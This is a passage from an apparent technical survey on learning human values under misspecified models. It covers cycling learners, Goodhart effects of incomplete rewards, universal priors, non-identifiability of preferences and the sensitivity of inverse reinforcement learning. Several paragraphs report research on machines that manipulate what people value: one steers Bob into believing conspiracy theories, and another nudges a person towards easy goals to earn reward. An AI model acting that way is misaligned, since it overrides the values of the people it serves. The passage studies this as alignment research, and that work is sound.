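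Feedback from actions can cause endless change even without a tie. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, gave the classic case of a monopolist learning about demand. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the monopolist can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price is better, with revenue of 68 against 20. The monopolist assumes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The correct values, a = 42 and b = 4, are both outside these ranges.

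After a long spell at the low price, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This matches the sales at a price of 2 but predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, so the monopolist expects revenue of 100 and raises the price. After a long spell at the high price, all the best fits match the 2 sales there and predict revenue of up to 60 at the low price. That is still far more than the 20 earned at the high price, so the monopolist lowers the price again. The price never settles, whereas with a correct model it would converge to the best one.

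The only equilibrium is a mixture that sets the high price in one period out of 36. Esponda and colleagues show that in some of Nyarko's examples the frequency of each action converges even though the action never does, while in other cases even the frequency keeps changing. If the frequency settles at one in 36 here, the average loss is 48/36, or about 1.3 out of 68. Endless switching can therefore lose less than a stable mistake. That loss would be harder to accept if one period in 36 brought irreversible harm.

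Planning ahead does not solve the problem either. According to the 2026 survey, Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack show that a learner who values future information may keep experimenting forever in cases where a short-sighted learner would have settled.

#### Settling on a harmless one

A false belief can also lead to exactly the right behaviour. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* describes a worker who chooses how hard to work under a progressive income tax, without realizing that the tax on an extra unit of income rises as they earn more. Suppose the true tax on an income z is z²/200. At an income of 50 the tax is 12.5, so the average rate is 25%, but the marginal rate is 50%.

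One version of the worker thinks tax is a fixed percentage of income. This worker learns the average rate, mistakes it for the rate on extra income, and works too hard. Another version allows for a fixed sum plus a fixed percentage. This worker's best-fitting percentage is the true rate on extra income at the level the worker actually earns, so the worker chooses the right amount of work despite still being wrong about the tax system. The second model has only one more adjustable number than the first, and it happens to be the one the worker needs for this decision.

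These wrong beliefs are harmless only while the decision stays the same. If we ignore random variation in income, the second worker who earns 50 believes that the tax is 0.5z − 12.5. If offered a job that pays 100, this worker would expect to pay 37.5 in tax but would actually pay 50. Similarly, the machine that believes the human values comfort chooses correctly between routes A and B, because A is both safer and more comfortable, but the same belief becomes dangerous once route C opens.

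### When the best available hypothesis loses

By Berk's theorem, a learner whose prior excludes the true values still generally converges on the best approximation among its hypotheses. That convergence can fail if the set of hypotheses is large enough.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) had a Bayesian learner fit curves to simple simulated data. For each data point they tossed a fair coin. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1 and y was noise around zero. On tails, both x and y were exactly zero. The learner considered polynomials of increasing degree and assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. That assumption was false, because half the points had no noise.

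The best hypothesis available was a flat line at zero. It had the smallest KL divergence from the truth and gave the best predictions of y. The prior also gave substantial weight to the class of flat lines. Yet as the data grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves, which predicted y badly. In one run with polynomials up to degree 50 and 100 data points, the learner's curve visibly followed the noise. Replacing the powers of x with many independent inputs gave essentially the same result. The same method worked very well when the noise was constant, which made the model correct.

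This happens because an average of false hypotheses can forecast better than any one of them, just as the even mixture of comfort and speed forecast the driver's behavior better than either did alone. Under Bayes' rule, a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The learner's mixture of curves scored higher than the flat line, so updating did not move the learner's belief away from the curves.

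The ln(1/w) bound for a hypothesis of weight w supports the same conclusion. It applies to every hypothesis in the prior, true or false, so the learner's logarithmic score cannot fall far behind that of the best one. But the bound does not guarantee good predictions of y, and for a CIRL machine it would not guarantee a good estimate of θ.

This qualifies the case for broad priors. Extra hypotheses do little harm when one of them is true, but when none is, they can give the posterior more ways to go wrong. People may well resemble the data that caused the failure, since someone can be exact about her medicine and careless about breakfast, and a machine that assumes a single β assumes she is equally careful about both. Grünwald and van Ommen tested regression, so it is a guess whether the failure carries over to learning values.

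They demonstrated their result by experiment, whereas an earlier proof by Grünwald and John Langford concerned a more artificial classification problem, and they leave open how often real data cause the same trouble. With a single model of large but fixed size, the learner did eventually find the best hypothesis, though it needed vastly more data than it would have with a correct model.

None of this contradicts Berk, whose theorem applies only under certain conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended his conclusion to much richer sets of hypotheses, but they had to limit how rich the set may be and require a minimum prior weight near the best fit. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the conditions in such theorems are considerably stronger than those that suffice when the model is correct.

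### Whether a wrong prior can still lead to the true values

What the machine learns depends on how the prior is wrong. If the prior gives no weight to the true values or to anything near them, the machine will never learn them, whatever it observes.

If the prior merely gives the truth too little weight, the machine can still learn it from enough choices. Suppose the prior in the driving example had also included safety, with the correct prediction of 60%, but at a probability of one in a million. Safety would start 13.8 nats behind comfort and gain an average of 0.105 nats on it with each choice. The two would be equally probable after about 132 choices, and after 200 safety would be favored by around 1,200 to 1.

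This recovery is possible only if the truth is identifiable, meaning that no false hypothesis makes the same predictions, and the prior pairs the true θ with the right human model.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman found another problem with very rich priors in 1986. A prior can put weight close to every possible distribution in the ordinary sense and still put none on small KL neighbourhoods of the truth, and then the machine may not find it. When the hypotheses have infinitely many adjustable parts, a prior that leaves nothing out in the ordinary sense therefore does not guarantee that the machine will learn the truth.

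Recovery can also take too long to be useful. If comfort predicted 62% instead of 80%, it would describe her ordinary driving almost perfectly. Safety would then gain only 0.0008 nats per choice, and starting from a probability of one in a million, it would need about 16,000 choices to become as probable as comfort. At one trip a day, that is 45 years. On routes A and B the delay would do her no harm, since A is better under both hypotheses. But the machine would go on choosing the road with the unguarded crossing for most of those 45 years, because a hypothesis can predict her usual trips well and still be wrong about the one choice on which comfort and safety disagree.

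## Choosing the set of possible human values

Making Θ larger makes it less likely to leave out a person's true values, but each added hypothesis leaves less prior weight for the others. If θ* has a prior weight of w and each choice favours it over its rivals by d nats on average, its posterior weight matches theirs after about ln(1/w)/d choices. When the rivals together give each of two options a probability of one half, d is at most ln 2 (one bit), and it reaches that only if the person never errs. For the person in the earlier example who takes her preferred option 73% of the time, d is about 0.11.

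### From lists of features to neural networks

The simplest design lists k features of the world and gives each one a weight:

R(s; θ) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Here φᵢ(s) measures feature i in state s, such as travel time or comfort, and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. Suppose each weight can take ten equally likely values. Ten features then give 10¹⁰ hypotheses, so finding the right one takes 23 nats of information, or about 210 choices at 0.11 nats each. An eleventh feature adds only 2.3 nats, or 21 choices.

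By this estimate, long lists add little difficulty, but the estimate holds only if her choices depend on every feature. If she never has to choose between a quiet route and a noisy one, d is zero for the weight on noise, and the machine will never learn that weight.

The list leaves out whatever the designer did not think of, and any values that aren't a weighted sum of the features. If someone wants either the heating on or the window open, but not both, no pair of weights describes her. The designer can add a feature for each pair of features, but ten features make 45 pairs, and specifying their weights takes another 104 nats.

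*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives reasons to expect that any list of possible human values will be incomplete. It compares reward functions to contracts, which stay incomplete because covering every case is impossible or too expensive, because enforcement is costly, and sometimes for strategic reasons. It advises AI researchers to design systems on the assumption that the reward will always differ from what people want.

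A machine could instead learn its features from the behaviour of many people, and then learn only the weights for the person it serves. This leaves less to learn about each person, but a concern that few others share, such as a rare allergy, may never become a feature.

A neural reward function computes the reward directly from inputs such as camera images. It can represent combinations that no designer would think to list, but it can't reward anything its inputs don't record, such as quiet in a house without a microphone. The amount of data needed to learn the function is hard to estimate. If each of a million parameters had ten equally likely values, singling out one setting of them all would take 2.3 million nats of information. But many settings compute nearly the same function, so the prior probability of functions close to the true one may be far larger than that figure suggests.

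Developers who learn rewards from human feedback usually train one network and maximise its output, which discards the uncertainty that CIRL relies on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the true objective typically improves at first and then gets worse as training pushes the learned reward up.

Some tasks allow a very large Θ without any of these devices. Laidlaw and colleagues had a machine help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where θ is a complete plan that gives the type of block at every point of an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier experiments. With a uniform prior, identifying one goal would take 921 nats of information. The human has about 20,000 possible actions, so each action can supply at most 9.9 nats on average, and at least 93 actions would be needed. Real houses resemble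 each other, which makes the task much easier, and the machine can dig a foundation long before it knows where the windows go. But even this Θ contains only finished buildings, so it leaves out a player who wants to put the roof on herself.

### When every θ omits something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the person wants more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a minimum value. The machine's reward increases with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and does not depend on the rest. The machine changes the world step by step to maximize this reward.

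Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. Moving resources to the first two raises the total to 20, when all four scores are 5. Moving more keeps raising the reward but lowers the total, until the first two scores are 7.07 and the others are zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculations, the total eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the reward included.

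They prove that if the process settles, every ignored attribute ends up at its floor, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes that count. Their main theorem is that, for any level of utility, a low enough floor for one ignored attribute guarantees that the machine will push the person's utility below that level.

This holds for every incomplete reward of this kind if and only if, at each level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough, given some technical conditions. The theorem would not apply if two attributes could always be traded one for one and the person always valued them equally, because an endless shift from one to the other would leave her no worse off.

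A CIRL machine has many candidate rewards, but if all of them leave out noise at night, so does their average. Once the machine's beliefs stop changing, it maximises that fixed average, and any uncertainty it still has about the other weights gives it no reason to avoid making noise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. If the machine keeps every ignored attribute unchanged, any gain in reward is a real gain, but it has to avoid disturbing things that nobody has told it about. Alternatively, the person can check at regular intervals and either change the reward or switch the machine off. In the worst case this is useless, because the machine might destroy a great deal of something she values for a tiny gain before her next check. If the machine wastes nothing, she can do better by always rewarding the J attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resources,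 and updating the reward before the world has changed much. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

These remedies work only if a person can add any attribute to the reward when it starts to matter. She can't do this if the machine's Θ is fixed.

#### Later results

Some later work replaces the competition for resources with a statistical model in which the proxy (the quantity the machine maximises) equals the true goal plus a discrepancy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result depends on how often the discrepancy is extreme. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, heavy optimisation does very little harm. If extreme values are more common than that, selecting for higher proxy scores can reduce the value achieved on the true goal, because the highest scores come mostly from the discrepancy. *The Strong, Weak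 and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the goal and the discrepancy are not independent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that designers cannot find in advance the point where the harm begins, and should therefore limit how hard a general-purpose system optimises.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about a person's values a reward must contain before a very capable machine can safely maximise it. Their lower bound is

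(1/p) × KL(V, b).

V is the lowest acceptable performance, on a scale whose maximum is 1, and b is roughly what the machine would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to her values. KL(V, b) is the divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are V and b. For each outcome, there is some chance that the machine is able to bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. A safe outcome is useful only if the machine can reach it, so the reward has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes.

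If V is 0.5 and b is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward needs 4 billion bits. That is only half a gigabyte, but a person making one two-way choice per second, at one bit per choice, would need more than a century to supply it. Marklund and colleagues think realistic figures are far higher. They suggest that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

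The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a machine that learns she would hate one flood can infer nothing about another. Human values have much more structure than this, and a list of features is one way to express it. Marklund and colleagues also consider a machine that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the bound may be just as large. But they still assume the groups are independent of each other, which is a poor description of someone who cares about the same few things everywhere.

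Their theorem is also limited to rewards fixed before the machine learns about its environment. They suggest that learning preferences during use, as CIRL does, might avoid the problem, but leave open whether it would. They do prove that a machine can gain from a reward containing very little information if it stays close enough to a harmless default policy.

### Including every computable value function

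Some defenders of CIRL reply that a prior covering all computable values is easy to describe. It includes every program that computes a value function and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of prior for prediction, and AIXI uses it for its beliefs about the environment. If the person's values are computable, the prior gives them positive weight.

Learning a value function that takes n bits to write down requires n ln 2 nats of data. For 1,000 bits, that is 693 nats, or more than 6,000 choices at 0.11 nats each. A value function that fills a megabyte would require eight million choices, even from someone who never errs and whose every choice supplies a full bit.

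Nobody can compute this prior exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce an answer. The same obstacle applies to AIXI, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes is not computable. A designer can limit the programs' length and running time, but Θ is then finite again and may leave out the person's values.

The proposal also does not say what the value function takes as input. One option is the machine's stream of observations. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines utility this way, but concedes that this may be its most questionable assumption, because it is like assuming that a person cares about her perceptions of her family rather than her family itself. A household machine with such a value function would assign the same value to a clean kitchen and to a convincing picture of one in front of its camera.

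The other option is to define values over the world itself. CIRL can do this only because both players see the same state and the designer has already defined what a state is. A universal prior over environments has no shared description of the state. Each program has its own internal variables, so a value function that measures the cleanliness of the kitchen from one program's variables can't be applied unchanged to another's.

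Even a value function over observations can lack the input it needs, because some programs in the prior predict observations only up to a certain moment. The machine must then decide what a history that breaks off is worth. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss two interpretations of the missing probability. It might be the chance that the agent dies, which would require a utility for dying at that point, or it might represent complete ignorance about what comes next. They argue that the second interpretation is at least as natural, and it leads to a different way of calculating expected utility.

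The most basic problem with a universal prior over value functions is that a value function alone predicts nothing. The machine can test a program that models the environment against each new camera image, but it can't test a program that only assigns a number to each history. It can update the probability of a value function only if it also has a model of how the human's values affect their actions, and the universal prior does not supply one.

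### When there is no θ* to find

Every design so far assumes that θ* exists and that the person knows it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that people do not already know their reward function. They have many partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each, and these preferences are reliable only in familiar situations. On this view, someone has to construct a full reward function by combining the partial preferences.

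In his example, an AI asks a person what she really wants, and she says money, then confirms it when asked if she is sure. If the AI assumes that she knows her own reward function, it maximises money, with disastrous results. An AI that assumes she has only partial models would go on to describe cases where she has money without the things she associates with it, such as one where she has plenty of money but can buy nothing and everyone despises her.

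Some invented numbers show how CIRL goes wrong here. Suppose the machine starts with a probability of 1% that she values only money, and assumes that if she doesn't, there is still a one in a thousand chance that she will mistakenly say she does. When she first says she values only money, the probability rises to 91%. If she says it again and the machine treats this as independent evidence, the probability rises above 99.98%. But both answers come from the same simplified picture of her life, so the second adds almost no evidence.

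A larger Θ would not prevent this. The machine's prior already gave 99% to other values, and the machine abandoned them because it took her answer as a report of θ*. Someone who has never tasted tea or coffee can find her answer by trying both, but in Armstrong's case the answer also depends on how somebody combines her partial preferences. A designer could include the result of every way of combining them in Θ, but her behaviour would not reveal which way is right. Armstrong accepts that assuming a known θ* is harmless in many circumstances and that the attempt to combine her preferences may fail, but he claims that the machine would at least keep asking.

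Psychologists have also found that people form some preferences only when somebody asks about them. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the assistance game by replacing the single θ with a set of goals in ordinary language, which can grow, shrink or change. A person might ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, then add, when asked, that it must contain no dairy. A language model proposes possible sets of goals, drops the unlikely ones and ranks the rest.

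The designer no longer has to list Θ in advance, but the right goal can still be missing if the language model never proposes it. Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included the right answer, their best method chose it every time. When a language model generated the candidates, the method was right only 33% of the time, about the same as a model that answered without tracking goals. Some of that drop may be because the second test did not supply the answer options, which made it harder. Ma and colleagues do not claim that their method converges on the right goals.

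In the cake example, the machine may also have influenced what the person wanted. She may have wanted to avoid dairy all along, or the machine's question may have given her the idea. In the formal game, the reward is the number of current goals that the machine has satisfied. Ma and colleagues' system does not plan ahead to maximise that number, but a machine that did could earn a higher reward by steering her towards many easy goals.

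Changes in a person's values are easier to handle when they don't depend on the machine, because Θ can contain sequences of values instead of single values. Suppose a person has one of two sets of values, and the prior gives a 1% chance each day that she switches to the other. A year without a switch lowers the log prior probability of her actual sequence by about 3.7 nats, and each switch lowers it by about 4.6 more. The total drop keeps growing, but slowly, and a larger Θ solves most of the problem.

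It doesn't solve the problem when the machine can affect which values she ends up with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob currently never wants to see them, but he would always want to if the system made him a believer. The first exposure is worth −100 by his present values, and each later one is worth 100 by his new values. A machine that judges each moment by the values Bob has at that moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two rounds ahead. Judging everything by his initial values avoids this, but if Bob starts out as a believer, the machine will keep him one.

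Both of Bob's possible sets of values are already in Θ, and the machine may know exactly how its actions would change his values, but it still needs a rule for whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine the rule. Each of the eight candidate rules they compared either encouraged influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. In many settings, the cautious rules didn't allow the machine to act.

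## Choosing the model of how people act on their values

Even if Θ contains a person's true values and they never change, the machine can become certain of the wrong ones, because it interprets everything she does through its human model. In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans described several ways this can happen. The machine can be wrong about what she was able to do, what she knew, or what she was planning.

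### Options, beliefs and plans

If a machine wrongly assumes that a person could have done something, it will conclude that she chose not to. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper, fuller pack in the same shop. Suppose that under one hypothesis she values the flashy pack at 1 and the plain one at 0, and under the other the values are reversed. She sees only the flashy pack, so she would buy it under either hypothesis, and the purchase is no evidence for either. But a Boltzmann model with β = 1 that includes both packs multiplies the odds that she prefers flashy packaging by e with each purchase. After ten purchases, those odds have grown by a factor of about 22,000.

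Freedman, Shah and Dragan also simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid with patches of lava, where reaching the goal earned 2. They varied the routes open to the person and the machine's list of those routes. The median loss was zero for every type of error in the list, but the average loss varied. When the best route was not open to the person and the list contained all of her routes plus some extra ones, the average loss was 0.23. When the list also left out some of her routes, the average rose to 2.06 and the worst loss was 24.7.

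In those worst cases, the person's choice was the worst item on the machine's list. For example, someone who has only two routes, both bad, takes the one with slightly less lava. If the machine's list includes that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the other bad route, it infers that she prefers lava and longer walks. Freedman and colleagues suggest including too many options in the machine's list rather than too few, which makes this outcome rarer. This would not have helped in the peanut shopper's case, where the machine's list already had too many options.

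The machine can go wrong in much the same way by misjudging what a person believes. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person walks to a café that has already closed. Suppose the machine starts with odds of 9 to 1 that she wants a coffee rather than a walk, but assumes that she knows the opening hours. It might then give the trip a probability of 2% if she wants coffee and 50% if she wants a walk. After seeing one trip, it would put the odds at nearly 3 to 1 that she wanted a walk.

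Long-term plans make the inference fragile. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A machine that assumes she enjoys boring tasks will predict her correctly on 99 days out of 100. If it gives a boring task a probability of 0.99 each day, its total error is 1.0 nats for the first 99 days and 4.6 for the last, or 5.6 in all. A machine that models the plan can do better, but only if it gets the details right. Its total error is 5.1 nats if it allows a 5% chance each day that she departs from the plan, but 7.3 if it allows 7%. In the second case, Bayes' rule favours the wrong explanation, that she enjoys boring tasks, by about 5 to 1. A machine with that explanation would expect her to ignore a shortcut to the goal.

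Closer observation might settle the matter, since someone studying for an exam doesn't behave quite like someone reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans grant this, but note that the better explanation doesn't always predict better. Linguists think sentences have a tree structure, yet language models with built-in trees predicted the next word less accurately than models that treated text as a sequence. Useful data are also scarce. Internet companies mostly have short records of many people, and even a long record may include the studying but not the exam.

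Their example of a bias is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would write it at once or never. Alice delays because she discounts hyperbolically, multiplying the value of an outcome t days away by a factor such as 1/(1 + 2t). Suppose doing the work has a value of −1 to her and the finished paper has a value of 4 a day later. Writing it today is then worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, and writing it tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 4/5 = 0.47. So each morning she prefers to wait until tomorrow, except on the last day, when waiting would get her nothing.

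Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on Alice's choices. One modeled her as rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days to write the paper, this learner assigned a high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the effort. When she then wrote it, the learner attributed the whole episode to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly its starting point. The other learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

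The second learner did better because its designers had thought of procrastination. One might hope to go further by letting the machine consider every way people might fall short of their values and find the right one from enough data.

### With unlimited data on behaviour

More data would solve some of these problems, but it would not help with Bob, a long-term smoker in the same essay. Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The hypothesis that he values smoking predicts what he would do in a wide range of situations, so observing him in more situations would not refute it. Most of us would still say he is addicted, and would not want his assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

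Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has claimed that inferring a person's goals stays hard even with unlimited data on behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong argued formally for a claim of this kind. They assume the machine knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so it has nothing left to learn from watching her. They model her as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. The machine knows the resulting policy, p(R), but not p or R separately.

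For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Whatever the machine does next, some reward function fits everything the machine knows and makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Suppose a woman makes tea every morning, and burns the toast whenever the phone rings. The sensible explanation is that she likes tea and unburnt toast, and is easily distracted. Four others predict exactly the same behaviour:

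| What she values | How she acts on it | What a machine would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every outcome is worth 0 | She does what she does, whatever she values | Anything at all |
| Whatever she actually does, worth 1 each time | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Make sure the toast burns when the phone rings |
| Avoiding whatever she actually does, which is worth −1 each time | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her doing everything she now does |
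| The opposite of her true values | Her true planner, applied to the opposite of what she values | Work against her |

Asking her doesn't help, because her answers are part of her behaviour. The woman in the last row would give the same answers as the real woman.

Mindermann and Armstrong show that a designer can't exclude these explanations by preferring simple ones, as the universal prior does. Any pair of planner and reward that explains the behaviour can generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The pairs in the first three rows consist of the policy plus a few simple instructions, which puts them within a few bits of that minimum. The pair in the last row is the true one with two minus signs added. If these take ten bits, the universal prior favours the truth over its opposite by 2¹⁰ to 1, about 1,000 to 1, and no observation will change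 those odds.

The first three pairs may be a worse problem, because the sensible explanation is probably much longer than they are, though Mindermann and Armstrong offer this only as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify exactly how strong each bias is, and that the policy does not determine this. Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and between people in the same culture, and even one person's can change with the order of the questions. If these judgements take 1,000 bits on top of the policy, the sensible explanation starts with odds of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against it. Someone could devise a programming language in which it was the shortest program, but only by building that explanation into the language.

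On their account, the machine needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. It cannot get these from observation. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. Fairly weak assumptions would rule out every explanation in the table. The woman never makes a mistake in the first two rows and makes one at every step in the third, so assuming that she sometimes errs and sometimes doesn't rules out all three. Assuming that she gets what she wants more often than someone acting at random rules out the last row. Many other wrong explanations would be consistent with both assumptions.

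The Boltzmann model is a much stronger assumption of the same kind, and it gets Alice's values wrong. Steinhardt and Evans discuss another assumption, that people's choices are closer to their true values when they have thought hard, consulted experts or tried out the options, but they add that turning this into a safe and workable algorithm remains difficult. Even deciding what counts as an action requires an assumption. If a pilot hits back by reflex when someone attacks him, the blow may reveal nothing about his values, but software that labels it as an action treats it as evidence of them.

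So a designer can't repair a wrong human model by adding every possible one to the prior. The prior would then include the true combination of values and planner, but also others that fit the person's behavior equally well, however much of it is observed. The designer has to choose a limited set of human models, and the true one will probably not be among them.

### How wrong a human model can be

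Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Designers can make their models more accurate, but he thinks they will never remove every error. The problem may be manageable if a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong inferred values, but he warns that it may be insurmountable in practice if the inferred values can be badly wrong.

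Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this question precise. Let f be the machine's human model, which turns each reward function into a policy, and let g be the way the person really turns her values into behaviour. With unlimited data the machine sees the policy g(R*) and learns some reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if three things hold:

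- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so what the machine learns is equivalent to the truth.
- The machine would also learn something equivalent to the truth if f were correct.
- The person never behaves in a way that f rules out.

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

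The Boltzmann model does well by the looser standard. The machine will learn which policies are best from anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. Someone who picks the best action 60% of the time and otherwise chooses at random meets this condition, although she isn't Boltzmann-rational. Alice doesn't meet it, because she usually waits when working would be better. The Boltzmann model still meets the stricter standard if β is wrong, but not if anything else about the model is wrong.

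A model of perfect rationality tolerates no errors by either standard. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, describes a person who gives up some reward to keep her choices varied. By the stricter standard, it tolerates errors only in how much she cares about variety.

With any of these models, a machine that assumes the wrong discount factor will infer the wrong values. Suppose a woman chooses equally often between a sandwich now, worth 10 to her, and a stew that takes five hours. If her discount factor is 0.9 per hour, the stew is worth 16.9 to her when it arrives, because 16.9 × 0.9⁵ = 10. A machine that assumes 0.99 infers a value of 10.5. As long as the stew takes five hours, the two errors cancel if the machine also plans with 0.99. Then she buys a pressure cooker that makes the stew almost at once, and the machine has to choose between the stew and a pie that it correctly values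 at 12. It serves the pie, although she would prefer the stew.

If the machine had assumed a discount factor of 0.91, it would have put the stew at 16.0 and served the right dish. This small error would have done little harm, but the 2023 paper could not show whether that holds in general, because it classed two reward functions only as equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured how far apart two reward functions are. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. It is 0.5 between a reward function with real preferences and one that is indifferent between all policies. A small distance guarantees that the person loses only a small share of what is at stake.

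They proved that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however small the error in the discount factor. Their example needs only three places, say a shop, a park and a home. A woman can walk home from the shop directly or through the park. Suppose that, starting from any reward function, we add 900 to the reward for walking from the shop to the park and subtract 1,000 from the reward for walking from the park to her home. With a discount factor of 0.9, the subtraction is worth −900 to her at the shop, so the two changes cancel and she behaves exactly as before. With a factor of 0.91, it is worth −910, which makes the park route worse by 10. If she had preferred that route by less than 10, she would now go straight home. Larger changes in the same ratio reverse stronger preferences, and an observer could not tell the two reward functions apart however long they watched her act with a factor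 of 0.9.

Errors about the world's dynamics have the same effect. Suppose the only way to get a drink is a faulty dispenser, which gives coffee half the time and tea half the time. One person values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and another has the opposite tastes. Both expect 0.5 from pressing the button, so they behave alike. If a machine's model puts the chance of coffee at 90%, a press is worth 0.9 to the first person and 0.1 to the second under that model. But the machine will learn the same values for both because they behave alike, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

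A further theorem covers any small departure from the assumed behaviour. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75%. If the model's probabilities are off by half a percentage point, the machine can mistake one person for the other. The mistake does her very little harm if she barely cares which she gets. But a careless person with a β of 0.001 behaves the same way when A is worth 10 more to her than B. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model avoids the problem, even if the designer requires all reward functions to have the same overall size.

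### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion using different measures. They measured error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and error in the learned values as the squared distance between the estimated θ and the true one.

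Hong and colleagues began with a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering a car. For any data set and any assumed model, there could be a person who matches the model almost perfectly in every state, and for whom every recorded action was the most likely one, but whose values the machine infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing her action probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. A driver, for example, would have to be especially likely to turn the wheel by 12.037 degrees and much less likely to turn it by 12.038. Such a driver is hard to imagine, and Hong and colleagues think the case is unlikely to arise in practice.

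Their positive result rules out such people:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here c is the minimum curvature of an action's log probability as θ changes. It must be greater than zero for both the assumed and the real behaviour. The average covers only the states the person visits. If the condition holds, halving the model's error halves the upper bound on the error in her inferred values.

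In the earlier example, a person chooses between A and B with a β of 2 while the machine assumes 1, an error of 0.067 nats per choice. Let θ be how much more she values A than B, somewhere between −2 and 2, with a true value of 1. Then c is about 0.07, so the squared error in the machine's estimate of θ is at most 1.9. In the long run the machine estimates θ at 2, so the actual squared error is 1.

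If Θ ran from −10 to 10, however, c would be less than a hundred-millionth. Someone with a very strong preference almost never picks the other option, so making the preference slightly stronger hardly changes her behaviour. The theorem would then allow an error of any size, although the actual error would still be 1. If her choices never depended on one of her values, such as how much she minds noise, c would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The guarantee is therefore weakest when Θ is large, although a larger Θ is less likely to leave out her true values.

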